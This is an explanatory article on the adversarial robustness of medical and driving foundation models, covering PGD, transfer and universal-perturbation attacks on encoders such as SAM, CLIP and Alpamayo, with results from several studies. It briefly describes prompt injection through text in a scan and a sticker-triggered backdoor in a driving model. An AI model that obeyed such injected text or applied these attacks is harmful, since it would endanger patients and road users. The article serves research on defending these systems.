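# Robustness of domain-specific foundation models in driving and medicine

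## Domain-specific foundation models and the meaning of robustness

A foundation model is a large model trained on broad data, usually without human labels, that others reuse as the starting point for many tasks. The best-known examples handle everyday text and photographs. A domain-specific foundation model supports several tasks within a single field. For example, a pathology model turns microscope images of tissue into numbers that a laboratory can use to detect cancer or estimate survival. A driving model turns camera images into a description of the road or a path for the car.

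Robustness is the degree to which a model keeps producing correct outputs when its inputs differ from those used to train and test it. The difference may come from a worn scanner, a wet lens, or a person who deliberately alters the input. A model that handles accidental changes well may still fail on deliberate ones.

Most specialised models start from the weights of a general model that anyone can download, so an attacker can study a model closely related to a hospital's without access to the hospital's copy.

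### Two routes to a specialised model

The cheaper route is to train a general model further on material from the field. Meta's Segment Anything Model outlines whatever object a user marks in a photograph. MedSAM and SAM-Med2D adapt it to outline tumours, polyps and other structures in medical images. *MedFM-Robust* (Cui, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested both on degraded scans. It also tested LLaVA-Med and MedGemma, which are medical vision-language models (VLMs) that take images and text and answer in text.

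LLaVA-Med is a version of LLaVA, a general VLM, trained further on biomedical images paired with instructions and model answers, a method called visual instruction tuning. *Foundation Models in Medical Imaging* (2025), a review of more than 150 studies, classifies this method as full fine-tuning, although LLaVA's image encoder stayed frozen throughout its own training. Dolphins, a driving VLM, is similarly a version of the general model OpenFlamingo, trained further on driving videos with questions and answers.

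In pathology, by contrast, developers train an encoder from scratch on slides alone, because stained tissue looks little like everyday photographs, expert labels are expensive, and large hospitals have hundreds of thousands of slides. A digitised slide has billions of pixels, too many for a graphics card, so developers cut it into tiles and train on those. The usual method, DINOv2, needs no labels. A "student" network learns to match the output of a "teacher" network on differently cropped or partly masked versions of the same tile. According to the review, the encoder UNI was trained this way on about 100 million tiles from more than 100,000 slides, and Virchow2 on 3.1 million slides from 225,000 patients. UNI2-h is a later and larger version of UNI.

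The routes overlap. REMEDIS, an earlier pathology encoder, started with weights learned from natural photographs before it was trained on slides. Even in models trained "from scratch", only the weights are new. UNI and Virchow2 use the vision transformer architecture and the DINOv2 training method, which both come from general computer vision, so they could inherit weaknesses in either one without inheriting any weights.

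### What sits between the pixels and the answer

A complete VLM has four parts that run in order. The encoder cuts the image into small squares, typically 14 or 16 pixels wide, and turns each into a list of numbers called an embedding. A projection layer, often a very small network, converts these embeddings to the format that the language model uses for words. The language model then processes the image and the question as one sequence. Finally, an output head converts the language model's internal numbers into an output, normally a probability for each possible next word.

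Many medical models have only part of the chain. MedSAM has no language model, and its decoder produces an outline from the image embedding and the user's box. UNI and Virchow2 output only embeddings. A laboratory that adopts one of them usually freezes the encoder, runs it on every tile of a slide, and trains a small head that pools thousands of tile embeddings into one prediction for the slide. Many heads can therefore share one encoder, and an image alteration that distorts the embedding distorts the input to all of them.

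Adaptation methods differ in how much they change the model. Prompt engineering changes only the wording of the input. Prompt learning (or prompt tuning) adds a few trainable embeddings to the input and leaves the model's weights unchanged. Linear probing trains a single layer on top of a frozen encoder. Adapters are small extra modules inserted between the frozen layers, which change the signal inside the model but not its original weights.

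LoRA, low-rank adaptation, also freezes the original weights but adds a correction to chosen weight matrices. Where the base model multiplies by a matrix W, the adapted model multiplies by

$$W' = W + BA$$

LoRA freezes a model's original weight matrix and trains an update to it, BA (up to a constant factor), where B and A are thin matrices with a small inner dimension r. For a 1,024 × 1,024 matrix, full fine-tuning starts from the base model's values and adjusts all 1,048,576 of them. At r = 16, the value Cui and colleagues used when they taught medical VLMs to locate findings in an image, LoRA trains 32,768 numbers, about 3% as many. Full fine-tuning takes the most computation and needs enough labelled data to avoid overfitting, but in their tests the fully fine-tuned segmentation models lost less accuracy on degraded scans than the LoRA versions.

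Reinforcement-learning post-training usually comes last. The model generates its own answers, rather than being shown correct ones as in the methods above. A scoring procedure grades these answers, and training raises the probability of the better-graded ones. This can alter the same weights as fine-tuning, but it trains the model towards whatever the scoring procedure rewards, including answers that were graded highly by mistake.

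### Alpamayo, a driving model from camera to path

*Foundation Models for Autonomous Driving Systems* (Wu, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) sorts existing work on foundation models in driving into perception, navigation and planning, decision-making and control, and end-to-end driving, where one model handles everything from sensor input to motion. NVIDIA's Alpamayo is an end-to-end vision-language-action model (VLA), which is a vision-language model that also outputs actions. Its weights and code are public, which makes it convenient for attack research.

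NVIDIA's *Alpamayo-R1* (2025) describes the design and training of a model that NVIDIA has since renamed Alpamayo 1. *Latency Analysis and Optimization of Alpamayo 1 via Efficient Trajectory Generation* (Jeon, Lee and colleagues, 2026) works out from the released code what the model does at run time. The model takes in sixteen images (the four latest frames from each of the front, front-zoom, left and right cameras), the car's own path over the past 1.6 seconds, and a short text prompt that asks for reasoning and then a trajectory.

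The encoder turns the images into tokens, the units that the language model processes. In the example from *Alpamayo-R1*, an image of 448 × 280 pixels yields 640 squares of 14 × 14 pixels, which the system condenses to 160 tokens. The language model then writes its reasoning one token at a time. NVIDIA trained it on texts in a format called Chain of Causation. Each text gives one driving decision and only the things in the scene that justify it. For example, the car yields because a pedestrian has stepped onto the crossing.

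A separate network of 2.3 billion parameters, the action expert, produces the path. It begins with 64 random pairs of acceleration and curvature, one pair for each tenth of a second, and refines them in ten rounds:

$$a \leftarrow a + 0.1 \cdot v(a, o, \text{Reason})$$

Here a is the current list of actions, o stands for the images and past motion, and v is the correction that the network computes. The network was trained to make v point from random noise towards what the human driver did. NVIDIA describes this decoder as diffusion-based, and the specific variant is flow matching. A simple model of vehicle motion converts the final list into 64 positions covering the next 6.4 seconds, so the path cannot contain a jump that no car could make, though it can still lead to a collision.

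Jeon and colleagues point out that there is no separate interface between the reasoning and the driving. The action expert directly uses the language model's stored intermediate results for the whole sequence, which consists of images, prompt, past motion and reasoning text. A disturbance to any of these could in principle affect the steering, and image information can reach the action expert without passing through the reasoning text. The text may not matter much in ordinary driving. When the same researchers made all candidate paths share one reasoning text instead of giving each its own, the paths were almost as varied.

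Training had three stages. NVIDIA first taught the VLM to represent driving actions and attached the action expert, then fine-tuned on the Chain of Causation data, then applied reinforcement learning with rewards for the quality of the reasoning, for agreement between reasoning and action, and for the path. *Alpamayo-R1* reports that the last stage raised reasoning–action consistency by 37%, so fine-tuning alone had left some reasoning that disagreed with the paths. During training, NVIDIA blocked the action expert's error signal from flowing back into the language model. This is not a defence, because an attacker who has the weights can still compute how changing a pixel would alter the path.

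Alpamayo is built on Cosmos-Reason, NVIDIA's specialised VLM for robots and vehicles, which is itself based on Alibaba's general Qwen family. The first Cosmos-Reason used Qwen2.5-VL, but Jeon and colleagues found that the released Alpamayo code builds on Qwen3-VL. Researchers need to establish which version Alpamayo uses before they can know which general model's weaknesses to look for in it.

### What developers offer in late 2026

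In August 2026, NVIDIA's *LLM Info*, a status page for the Alpamayo family, listed three models with open weights under a licence that permits commercial use, along with NVIDIA's own scores for them.

| Model | Size | Date | Open-loop error | Closed-loop score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpamayo 1 Nano (formerly Alpamayo-R1) | 10 billion parameters | announced January 2026 | 1.22 m | 0.73 |
| Alpamayo 1.5 Nano | 10 billion | March 2026 | 0.916 m | 1.37 ± 0.10 |
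| Alpamayo 2 Super | 34 billion | August 2026 | 0.911 m | 1.50 ± 0.13 |

The last two columns come from different kinds of test. In an open-loop test, the model receives recorded footage, and its output does not affect what it sees next. The error here is the average distance between the recorded path and the closest of six paths the model proposes. In a closed-loop test, a simulator carries out the model's decisions, so a small mistake changes the next image and can grow. From Alpamayo 1 to 1.5, the open-loop error fell by a quarter while the closed-loop score nearly doubled. A change in one measure is a poor guide to the size of the change in the other, whether the model has improved or an attacker has damaged its performance.

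NVIDIA describes all three as cloud-side teachers and expects cars to run smaller models that carmakers distil from them. In distillation, the small "student" learns to reproduce the teacher's outputs or internal features. NVIDIA expected the first production vehicles with distilled models around late 2026 or early 2027, and its research director Marco Pavone cautioned against counting downloads (more than 600,000 by August) as deployment. The chipmaker Renesas announces a version of Alpamayo 1.5 for its own automotive platform on a provisional page, *Alpamayo1.5-10B*. In November 2026 Leiphone's *英伟达博客发声*, an article in the Chinese trade press, reported a further model named Alpamayo 2 Edge. An attack that works on the open teacher may also work on the student in the car, but researchers have to measure whether it does.

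Other companies already connect language models to vehicles. Wu and colleagues give the examples of Li Auto, which uses a VLM to recognise traffic scenarios, and the Japanese firm TIER IV.

It is less clear how widely foundation models are used in medicine. The 2025 review lists the weights of UNI and Virchow as available and those of Virchow2G, a larger version of Virchow2, as closed. It describes the use of foundation models in medical imaging as being at an early stage. A year later, Cui and colleagues write of "widespread clinical deployment" but give no count of hospitals or products. The review's more cautious assessment seems safer, because regulators authorise finished products for stated purposes and a downloadable encoder is not yet such a product.

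### Adversarial examples and how to find them

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered, often too slightly for a person to notice, to make a model err. For example, someone could alter a chest X-ray that shows disease so that a model labels it healthy, while a radiologist sees no change. To make tests repeatable, researchers fix a perturbation budget, ε, which is the largest change they allow to any single pixel value. Pixel values run from 0 to 255, so ε = 8/255 lets each value move up or down by at most 8.

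Tiny changes to an image can be enough to fool a model because their effects add up across many pixels. A very simple model might multiply each pixel value by a weight and add the results to get a score. An attacker who knows the weights can change every value by ε in whichever direction lowers the score. Random noise of the same size changes some values in the wrong direction, so most of the effect cancels. An ordinary input of 224 × 224 pixels in three colours has 150,528 values. If all weights have the same size, the attacker's change moves the score about 388 times as far as typical noise does (the square root of 150,528). Real networks are not simple sums, so the figure carries over only roughly, but the same effect explains why passing a noise test is weak evidence that a model can resist an attacker.

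Since the weights of a deep network do not reveal the best direction at a glance, attackers search for it. The standard method is projected gradient descent, PGD. One step is

$$x_{t+1} = \Pi_{x,\varepsilon}\left( x_t + \alpha \cdot \operatorname{sign}\left( \nabla_{x_t} L(f(x_t), y) \right) \right)$$

The original image is x, and x_t is the altered image after t steps. L measures how wrong the output f(x_t) is relative to the correct answer y. For each pixel, the sign of the gradient ∇ shows whether raising the pixel's value would increase or decrease L. Each step moves every pixel by α in the direction that increases L. The projection Π then returns any pixel that is more than ε from its original value, or outside the valid colour range, to the nearest allowed value. With ε = 8 and α = 2, a pixel that starts at 100 can reach 108 after four steps. A fifth step would take it to 110, but the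 projection returns it to 108. Attackers typically run tens of steps, often from several random starting points.

PGD can target any part of a system if the attacker changes L. Against an encoder, L can be the distance between the embeddings of the original and altered images. This version needs no diagnosis or label, so an attacker can use it without knowing what task the hospital built on top of the encoder. L can also reward a particular false sentence from a VLM or a path that leaves the lane from a driving VLA.

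### Other attacks, and failures with nobody behind them

PGD as written is a white-box attack because it needs the model's weights. Someone who downloads an open pathology encoder can run it. In a black-box attack, the attacker does not have the weights and may see only the answers of a hosted service, such as a medical chatbot that accepts photographs of skin. The attacker can then try a transfer attack, building the altered image on an available model in the hope that it also works on the target model. For a driving model fine-tuned from Qwen3-VL, the obvious model to build it on is Qwen3-VL.

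Ordinary PGD computes a new alteration for each image. A universal perturbation is one fixed pattern that causes errors on many images, so an attacker could prepare it once and add it to every scan that leaves a compromised machine. For both methods, the attacker needs access to the digital image somewhere between sensor and model. An adversarial patch does not require this access because it is a visible pattern that someone prints and places in the scene, for instance on the back of a lorry. The ε limit no longer applies, but the patch has to work at different distances and angles and in changing light.

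Models that process language are also vulnerable to prompt injection, in which text in the input acts as an instruction. A VLM may pick up such text from an image. For example, a radiologist would dismiss a line typed into the margin of a scan telling the reader to report no abnormality, but a model might follow it. In a backdoor attack, someone uses the training data or the training process to plant a behaviour before deployment, and it stays hidden until a chosen trigger appears. A driving model with a backdoor might brake normally except when the car ahead carries a certain sticker. Tests on ordinary inputs would not reveal this behaviour.

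A corruption is a degradation of the input that is not caused by an attacker. Cui and colleagues simulate the streaks that metal implants leave in CT scans, ghost images in MRI and bubbles in endoscopy, as well as general noise and blur. They grade each corruption on five levels by how much the image differs from the original. Distribution shift is broader and includes any difference between training and deployment conditions, even when every image is sharp. For example, laboratories stain tissue with slightly different recipes and scan it on different machines, so slides from a new hospital can contain colours that were rare in a pathology encoder's training slides.

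### What the percentages mean

Clean accuracy is the share of correct answers on unaltered inputs. Robust accuracy is the share of correct answers on attacked inputs, under a stated attack and budget. Robust accuracy is an optimistic figure because an attack may miss adversarial examples that exist, and a stronger attack can only lower the result. A model with higher clean accuracy can do worse than another once inputs are altered. On questions about medical images, Cui and colleagues measured 67.0% for Gemini-2.5-flash and 50.0% for GPT-4o-mini. When the images were corrupted, Gemini's accuracy fell by 36.1 points to about 31%, while GPT-4o-mini's fell by about an eighth to about 44%.

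The attack success rate is the share of attempts that meet a study's own definition of success, which varies a good deal between studies. Suppose a model classifies 90 of 100 scans correctly, but only 45 after an attack. The success rate is 55% if every wrong answer after the attack counts, and 50% if it is calculated only over the scans that the model had right beforehand. If success requires one particular false diagnosis and the attack produces it 20 times, the rate is 20%. Definitions vary further in driving studies, where success may mean that the description of the scene changed, that the planned path moved by more than a set distance, or that the simulated car crashed.

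The reported rate also depends on the attack budget, the number of PGD steps, access to the weights and the choice of test images. An 80% rate in one study and a 40% rate in another therefore do not show which model is weaker. Rates from a single study can rank the models, at least against the attack tested, if the images, the budget and the definition of the rate are held constant.

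## How a base model's weaknesses pass to the models built on it

A hospital that fine-tunes a public model can keep the new weights, training scans and labels private, but the original weights remain public. Those weights can be enough for a transfer attack, in which inputs designed to fool one model also fool another. Ban and Dong showed in 2022 that such an attack can work with a single perturbation applied to every image. In 2024, three groups, each using a different kind of base model, computed a separate perturbation for each image, which usually does more damage.

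### An attack that needs no labels

An embedding-distance attack, which needs neither the task nor a label, looks for the permitted perturbation δ that moves the encoder's output furthest from where it was:

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} \; d\big(f(x+\delta),\, f(x)\big)$$

Here f is the public encoder, x is the original image, and d is some measure of the distance between two embeddings. The formula contains no head, and the embedding of the original image takes the place of the label. PGD can solve this, but the attacker typically starts by adding a little random noise to the image, because at the original image the distance is zero and the gradient gives no usable direction.

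Pulfer, Belousov and colleagues, in *Task-Agnostic Attacks Against Vision Foundation Models*, compare attacks on a general encoder, DINOv2, with attacks aimed at a single task, using a photograph of a horse. A perturbation aimed at a segmentation head did not change the label "horse". One aimed at the classifier changed the label to "cow" but did not affect the segmentation. A perturbation aimed at the encoder fooled both the classifier and the segmentation head. However, a task-specific attack does more damage to the one task it targets.

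The attacker still needs the image. *Downstream Transfer Attack* (Zheng, Ma and colleagues, 2024) points out that someone who never sees the downstream images can only prepare a universal pattern in advance.

### A three-pixel example

An encoder might multiply three pixels by the weights w = (3, −2, 1) and add the results to get a single number. If an attacker can change each pixel by at most ε = 0.1, they can raise the first and third pixels by 0.1 and lower the second by 0.1. This raises the output by 0.3 + 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.6, the largest change possible within that limit.

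Suppose the hospital's fine-tuning changes the weights to (2.5, −2.2, 0.4). The attacker does not know this and uses the old perturbation, which moves the new output by 0.25 + 0.22 + 0.04 = 0.51. Because no weight has changed sign, an insider with the private weights could not do better. If fine-tuning had instead produced (−1, 2, 3), the old perturbation would have moved the output by −0.1 − 0.2 + 0.3 = 0.

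So inheritance depends on both how far and in what direction fine-tuning moves the weights. Doubling all three weights would be a large change, yet the old perturbation would then move the output by 1.2. The encoder with weights (−1, 2, 3) is safe only from an attacker working from the wrong weights. An attacker who had the right ones could still move its output by 0.6, so it is no more robust than the original.

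The same reasoning applies to LoRA. A layer with the adapted matrix W + BA responds to a small disturbance δ with Wδ + BAδ. The attacker can compute Wδ exactly. To protect the model, the private term BAδ would have to cancel Wδ, and ordinary training on clean images does not reward this.

### Segment Anything and its medical descendants

Segment Anything (SAM) has an image encoder, a small encoder for the user's clicks or boxes, and a small decoder that draws the outline. Developers who adapt SAM usually fine-tune the image encoder and train the two small parts from scratch, so the image encoder is the part that the public and private versions share. Xia, Yang and colleagues (2024) attack only this encoder in *Transferable Adversarial Attacks on SAM and Its Downstream Models*. Their method, UMI-GRAT, has an offline stage and a stage for each image.

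Offline, they compute a universal perturbation as a starting point. In each of seven rounds, they update two copies of the perturbation on 20,000 everyday images, half of them from SAM's own training set. They update one copy with ordinary attack steps, five per image, and change the other by the smallest amount that pushes each image's embedding past a set distance. They then average the two copies and begin the next round. They reason that a perturbation that works on thousands of different images must exploit something in the encoder itself, which is more likely to survive fine-tuning than a quirk of one image.

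For a particular CT scan, the attack first adjusts the pattern with a single step meant to bring the scan's average embedding closer to that of natural images, since SAM learned from photographs. Ten further steps follow, and here the attacker runs into what Xia and colleagues call a deviation, a gap between the gradient of the public encoder and that of the private one. A gradient is a product of the responses of successive layers. For two layers with responses F₁ and F₂, the attacker computes F₁F₂. If fine-tuning has added H₁ and H₂, the correct product is

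$$(F_1 + H_1)(F_2 + H_2) = F_1F_2 + F_1H_2 + H_1F_2 + H_1H_2$$

The attacker knows only the first of the four terms on the right. Each additional layer adds more unknown terms, so small changes throughout a deep network can cause the attacker to step in a poor direction.

UMI-GRAT deals with this by treating the unknown changes as random noise. Let Δᵢ be the difference between the altered and the original image at the output of layer i, out of m layers. The attack then maximises

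$$\left\| \Delta_m + \frac{1}{m-1}\sum_{i=1}^{m-1} z_i \, \Delta_i \right\|$$

where the zᵢ are random numbers, drawn again at each step. Without the sum, this is the plain embedding distance. With it, a perturbation that depends on the exact arrangement of the public weights scores badly on many draws, so the search favours perturbations that still work when the layers change a little.

The medical target was a version of SAM with LoRA added to its smallest encoder, trained to outline organs in abdominal CT scans. Xia and colleagues scored it with the Dice coefficient, which ranges from 0 when the predicted and true outlines do not overlap to 100 when they match exactly. The model averaged 81.88 on clean scans. An ordinary iterative attack on public SAM, which could change each pixel by up to 10 out of 255, lowered the average to 40.83. The best earlier transfer method lowered it to 25.7,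 and UMI-GRAT lowered it to 5.22. Altering a 512 × 512 image took about a third of a second on one graphics card.

Almost all of the gain on CT came from the noise correction. Adding only this correction to the ordinary attack lowered the score to 6.34, while adding only the universal starting pattern lowered it to 37.54. On a version of SAM that finds camouflaged animals in photographs, the ordinary attack already cut a structural similarity score from 0.883 to 0.372, and UMI-GRAT lowered it only slightly further, to 0.360. Specialising in CT had given the medical model some protection against the ordinary transfer attack, but that protection disappeared once the attacker allowed for the missing gradient terms, so a hospital that tested only the ordinary attack would have underestimated its risk.

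These results cover one medical model and one set of scans, all altered digitally. Xia and colleagues tested no foundation models outside the SAM family and offered no defence. Even within the family, UMI-GRAT did not always beat the ordinary attack. It did slightly worse when they built perturbations on SAM's middle-sized encoder and tried them on the other two sizes.

### The 2025 follow-up

Qin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *SAM Encoder Breach by Adversarial Simplicial Complex Triggers Downstream Model Failures*, reran the UMI-GRAT attack as a baseline and largely confirmed the results that Xia and colleagues had reported. On the version of SAM that marks shadows, the error rate rose from between 1% and 1.5% without the attack to 11.96% with it, close to the 12.46% originally reported.

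The VeSCA attack searches for a region of harmful images around the original, made up of four simplexes. A simplex is the set of all weighted averages of a few corner points, so three corners give a triangle and four give a tetrahedron. VeSCA finds the first corner with an embedding-distance attack, then creates starting corners for the other simplexes by cutting that image into patches and rotating and shuffling them. It adds further corners one at a time, optimizing for both large volume and high embedding distance at randomly sampled points inside each simplex. The final adversarial image is a random point from the resulting region. The hope is that a point in the middle of a large harmful region will still be harmful after fine-tuning has shifted the region's edges.

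VeSCA also replaces the universal pattern, which is harder to prepare, with a step that uses just 40 images from SAM's training set. While the attack pushes the altered image's embedding away from the original's, it also pulls that embedding towards the average embedding of the 40 images. In a test on shadows, this step raised the error caused by the attack from about 6% to 11.5% and did slightly better than starting from the UMI-GRAT pattern. The attack is therefore easier to prepare than the 2024 work suggested.

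VeSCA did modestly more damage than UMI-GRAT. The headline figure of 12.7% is a relative gain on one model, SAM-Road, which traces road networks in aerial images. SAM-Road found 67.9% of the road network on clean images, 23.0% under UMI-GRAT and 20.0% under VeSCA. The drop from 67.9% to 23.0% may be more informative than the gap between the attacks, since the tests included encoders with all their weights fine-tuned as well as ones with adapters. Qin and colleagues did not test a medical model, so the evidence for the CT result still comes from the 2024 experiment.

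The Attack-SAM baseline shows why the encoder is the right target. It attacks the complete public model, including the decoder, and left SAM-Road at 47.1%. Perturbations that exploit the public decoder have little effect on a model with a different decoder.

### One perturbation, several tasks

SAM and its descendants all draw outlines of some sort, but the models built on CLIP, a general model that learned to match pictures with captions, do more varied tasks. In *As Firm As Their Foundations*, Hu, Gu and colleagues (2024) used public CLIP encoders to attack more than 20 of these models, which perform segmentation, object detection, image captioning and visual question answering. Their attack, at ε = 8/255, tries to alter an image so that the embedding of every patch at every layer points in a different direction from the original embedding.

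The damage varied widely between tasks. The segmentation model SAN fell from 54.1 on clean images to 6.1 under attack. Under the stronger of the two versions of the attack, detectors kept on average 29% of their clean performance on types of object seen in training and 14% on new types. Question answering held up best, at 67%. Hu and colleagues suggest that these models partly guess from the wording of the question and so depend less on the image. That would make them harder to attack through pixels, but a model meant to read scans needs to rely on the image.

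The test included two question-answering models, LLaVA and OpenFlamingo, which are the bases of LLaVA-Med and Dolphins respectively. LLaVA's accuracy fell from 54.1% to 37.6%, and OpenFlamingo's from 31.9% to 20.8%. Hu and colleagues did not test LLaVA-Med or Dolphins. Separate experiments examined transfer between driving VLMs and are described with the attacks on those models.

The choice of distance measure made a large difference. When Hu and colleagues used the same CLIP encoder but measured distance by the size of the change in the features, as an earlier attack had done, SAN still scored 34.3. CLIP's training compares embeddings by their angle, so angle probably carries more of the meaning. An attacker or developer who tests a model with the wrong measure could conclude that it is robust when it is not.

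### How much fine-tuning changes

If inheritance depends on how much fine-tuning changes the encoder, methods that freeze the original weights should preserve more of the weakness. Zheng and colleagues tested this on vision transformers pretrained in three ways: AugReg, which uses labels; MAE, which fills in masked parts of images; and DINO, the predecessor of DINOv2. They adapted each to ten image collections by full fine-tuning, by LoRA, and by AdaptFormer, which adds small trainable modules beside the frozen layers.

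The attack alters images to lower the cosine similarity between their original and altered embeddings. It starts with the first layer. If the similarity stays above 0.25, it attacks all the layers from a third of the way up the network, then repeats the attack on the four where similarity fell most. MAE models were weakest in their early layers, DINO models in the middle and AugReg models near the end. The success rate is the share of all test images that the fine-tuned model got wrong, including any it would have got wrong without the attack.

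| Pretraining | Full fine-tuning | LoRA | AdaptFormer |
|---|---|---|---|
| AugReg | 96.44% | 95.78% | 95.15% |
| MAE | 94.77% | 95.57% | 94.90% |
| DINO | 88.13% | 94.32% | 95.90% |
| Average | 93.11% | 95.22% | 95.32% |

Zheng and colleagues conclude that the lighter methods are more vulnerable, but the averages alone only weakly support this. The order is reversed for AugReg, and about two-thirds of the gap between full fine-tuning and LoRA comes from one case, the DINO model adapted to photographs of house numbers. Success rates this close to 100% also leave little room for differences to show.

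The difference between fine-tuning methods is clearer when attacks succeed less often. Ban and Dong's universal perturbation succeeded 51% of the time against full fine-tuning, 63% against LoRA and 67% against AdaptFormer. Zheng and colleagues also attacked models whose base had undergone adversarial training (training on attacked images). Success rates fell below 30% for full fine-tuning and below 45% for LoRA, with LoRA's rate almost 10 points higher. LoRA therefore seems to preserve more of the base model's weakness, although the choice of method hardly matters against a strong attack on an ordinary base model.

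The studies above concern images. In *Adversarial Robustness of Open-source Text Classification Models and Fine-Tuning Chains*, Qin, Li and colleagues (2024; a different team from the one behind VeSCA) collected 45,688 text classifiers from the model-sharing site Hugging Face and found that about 65% were listed as built on another model. They then ran six attacks, which change characters, words or whole sentences, on ten pairs of a base model and a model fine-tuned from it. On average, 78.57% of the altered texts that fooled the base model also fooled the fine-tuned one.

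The introduction of the same study gives this figure as 71.3%, and the description of the method does not make clear whether the team reused the altered text or attacked the same original sentence again. If they attacked the original again, part of the overlap would be chance, because the attacks succeeded 52.7% of the time over all the models, so two unrelated models would also share many vulnerable sentences. The test sentences were English film and product reviews, but some of the models, judging by their names, classify Japanese text or Spanish tweets, so it is hard to say what counts as a correct answer for them.

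The same study found that fine-tuning can add weaknesses as well as pass them on. In the eight BERT pairs, the fine-tuned model was easier to attack than its base, by 16.84 points on average. In the two Electra pairs, the fine-tuned model was harder to attack. Two pairs are too few to attribute this difference to the architecture, especially since their tasks also differed from the rest.

### Robustness can be inherited too

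If a weak encoder endangers the models built on it, a robust one should protect them. Nern, Georgi and colleagues (2022), in *On Transfer of Adversarial Robustness from Pretraining to Downstream Tasks*, proved a version of this for the simplest kind of adaptation, a linear head on a frozen encoder. They define the encoder's adversarial sensitivity on n images as

$$S = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \max_{\|\delta\| < \varepsilon} \big\| g(x_i+\delta) - g(x_i) \big\|_2$$

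where g is the encoder. This is the average of the largest embedding distances that an attacker could achieve, so the quantity that measures the attack also measures the protection. On the same images, the average loss under attack can exceed the average clean loss by at most

$$L_{\text{adv}} - L \;\le\; C \cdot \|W\| \cdot S$$

W is the head's weight matrix and ‖W‖ a measure of its size. The loss changes by at most C times the change in the model's output, a condition called Lipschitz continuity, and a linear head's output changes by at most ‖W‖ times the change in the embedding. These two limits together prove the bound. For the usual classification loss, C is 2 and ‖W‖ is the length of the longest row of W. If that length is 2 and S is 1, an attack can raise the average loss by at most 4. To extend the bound to unseen images, Nern and colleagues also assume that the loss has a maximum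 and that the n images are an independent random sample. This adds a term to the bound that shrinks as n grows and, at 95% confidence with 1,000 images, is about 4% of the maximum loss.

A second theorem guarantees that the prediction for a single image cannot change if every allowed perturbation moves the image's embedding by less than its margin to each rival class. That margin is the gap between the top class's score and the rival's, divided by the distance between the two classes' rows in W. If "tumour" scores 5, "healthy" scores 2, and their rows are 1.5 apart, the margin is 3 / 1.5 = 2, so the diagnosis is safe as long as no allowed perturbation moves the embedding by 2 or more.

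Nern and colleagues tried this on an encoder adversarially trained on ImageNet, a large dataset of everyday photographs, where its sensitivity was 1.27. They then trained linear heads for three other datasets.

| Downstream images | Sensitivity S | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intel Image (scenes) | 2.75 | 91.2% | 85.3% |
| CIFAR-10 (tiny photographs, enlarged) | 15.7 | 92% | 16% |
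| Fashion-MNIST (tiny pictures of clothes, enlarged) | 53.2 | 87% | 0% |

Robustness carried over to images similar to the training data but mostly disappeared on other images, and clean accuracy did not predict the loss. This is discouraging for medicine, because stained tissue slides also look very different from everyday photographs. But measuring S requires no labels, so a laboratory could measure it on its own images before training any head. PGD may miss the worst perturbation, in which case the measured S is too low and cannot serve as a guarantee.

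The bound is also loose. For a different encoder, trained on the CIFAR-100 images and adapted to CIFAR-10, the bound allowed the loss to rise by about 8.6, but the measured rise was 0.74. A high S therefore does not prove that a model will fail, because the head may give little weight to the parts of the embedding that an attacker can move.

The bound does not predict robustness after full fine-tuning, because fine-tuning changes the encoder g, so the S measured beforehand no longer applies. In the experiments, full fine-tuning greatly reduced robustness in some cases and greatly increased it in others. With the CIFAR-100 encoder, robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 42.2% with a linear head but 3.9% after full fine-tuning. With the ImageNet encoder, robust accuracy on Fashion-MNIST rose from 0% to 63.5%. The proof also does not cover nonlinear heads such as SAM's decoder.

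### When inheritance should fail

Inheritance should be weakest when a developer retrains all the weights on data very unlike the original. For example, when DINO was adapted to house numbers, the attack from the base model succeeded 37% of the time after full fine-tuning, compared with 78% after LoRA. The medical SAM shows that unfamiliar data alone may not be enough to weaken inheritance, at least when the adaptation uses LoRA.

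An attack should fail if it is developed on the wrong base model. LLaVA's accuracy on questions fell to 37.6% when Hu and colleagues built the perturbation on one CLIP encoder, but only to 50.2% when they used another with a different architecture. This is one reason it matters which Qwen version Alpamayo is built on. However, two of the segmentation models suffered more from the mismatched encoder than from the matching one. Attacks were much weaker when they were built on encoders that had the same architecture as the attacker's CLIP model but were trained to classify images. This is some evidence that models trained by the same method can have the same weaknesses even if they don't share weights, as might happen with UNI and Virchow2. Direct tests are needed to show whether attacks transfer between pathology encoders.

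A robust base model should pass on few weaknesses if the downstream images resemble its training data and the developer keeps the encoder frozen. In experiments by Zheng and colleagues, models kept some of the robustness even after full fine-tuning.

None of these conditions rules out an attack by someone who obtains the private weights, because that attacker no longer relies on transfer. The conditions also don't apply to backdoors, which can survive fine-tuning for different reasons.

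## What specialisation changes: data, fine-tuning method and task

A specialised model can inherit weaknesses from its base model and still be more robust overall, because training on field data might remove other weaknesses, though it might also add new ones. Researchers could test the effect of specialisation directly by giving a general model and its specialised version the same altered inputs, but they rarely do. They usually compare a medical or driving model with an unrelated general one, so any difference in robustness could also come from the models' size, architecture or training method.

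Some comparisons are even less controlled. Dong, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Survey on Adversarial Attack and Defense for Medical Image Analysis*, cite several studies in which attacks did more damage on medical images than on everyday photographs. They also note that medical datasets are often small and unbalanced, which makes overfitting more likely. But such studies cannot show that medical training made a model more vulnerable, because a model that grades eye scans and one that recognises animals differ in their images, task and training data.

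### The MedFM-Robust benchmark

Cui and colleagues tested five VLMs and two segmentation models on 40 types of corruption, across eight kinds of medical imaging. Twelve types, such as blur, noise, JPEG compression and rotation, can affect any image. Each of the other 28 imitates a fault specific to one kind of imaging, such as acoustic shadows in ultrasound or uneven stain colours in pathology.

Different corruptions are made comparable using structural similarity (SSIM), a score that compares local brightness, contrast and structure in two images and equals 1 for identical images. The corrupted image has an SSIM of 0.90 to 0.98 with the original at the mildest of the five levels, and 0.50 to 0.59 at the harshest. For each type of corruption, a search adjusts the strength until the score falls in the right range, although some types never reach the harshest level. SSIM gives no extra weight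 to the parts of the image that matter for diagnosis, so a bubble that hides a polyp can count as no worse than one over healthy tissue.

The benchmark measures robustness to corruptions, not to attacks, which search for the change that would do the most harm to a particular model. A model can be more robust to one without being more robust to the other. Pulfer and colleagues describe earlier research in which several encoders trained without labels, including DINO, were more robust to corruptions. However, DINO's training made classifiers no harder to attack than ordinary training with labels did.

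### LoRA compared with full fine-tuning

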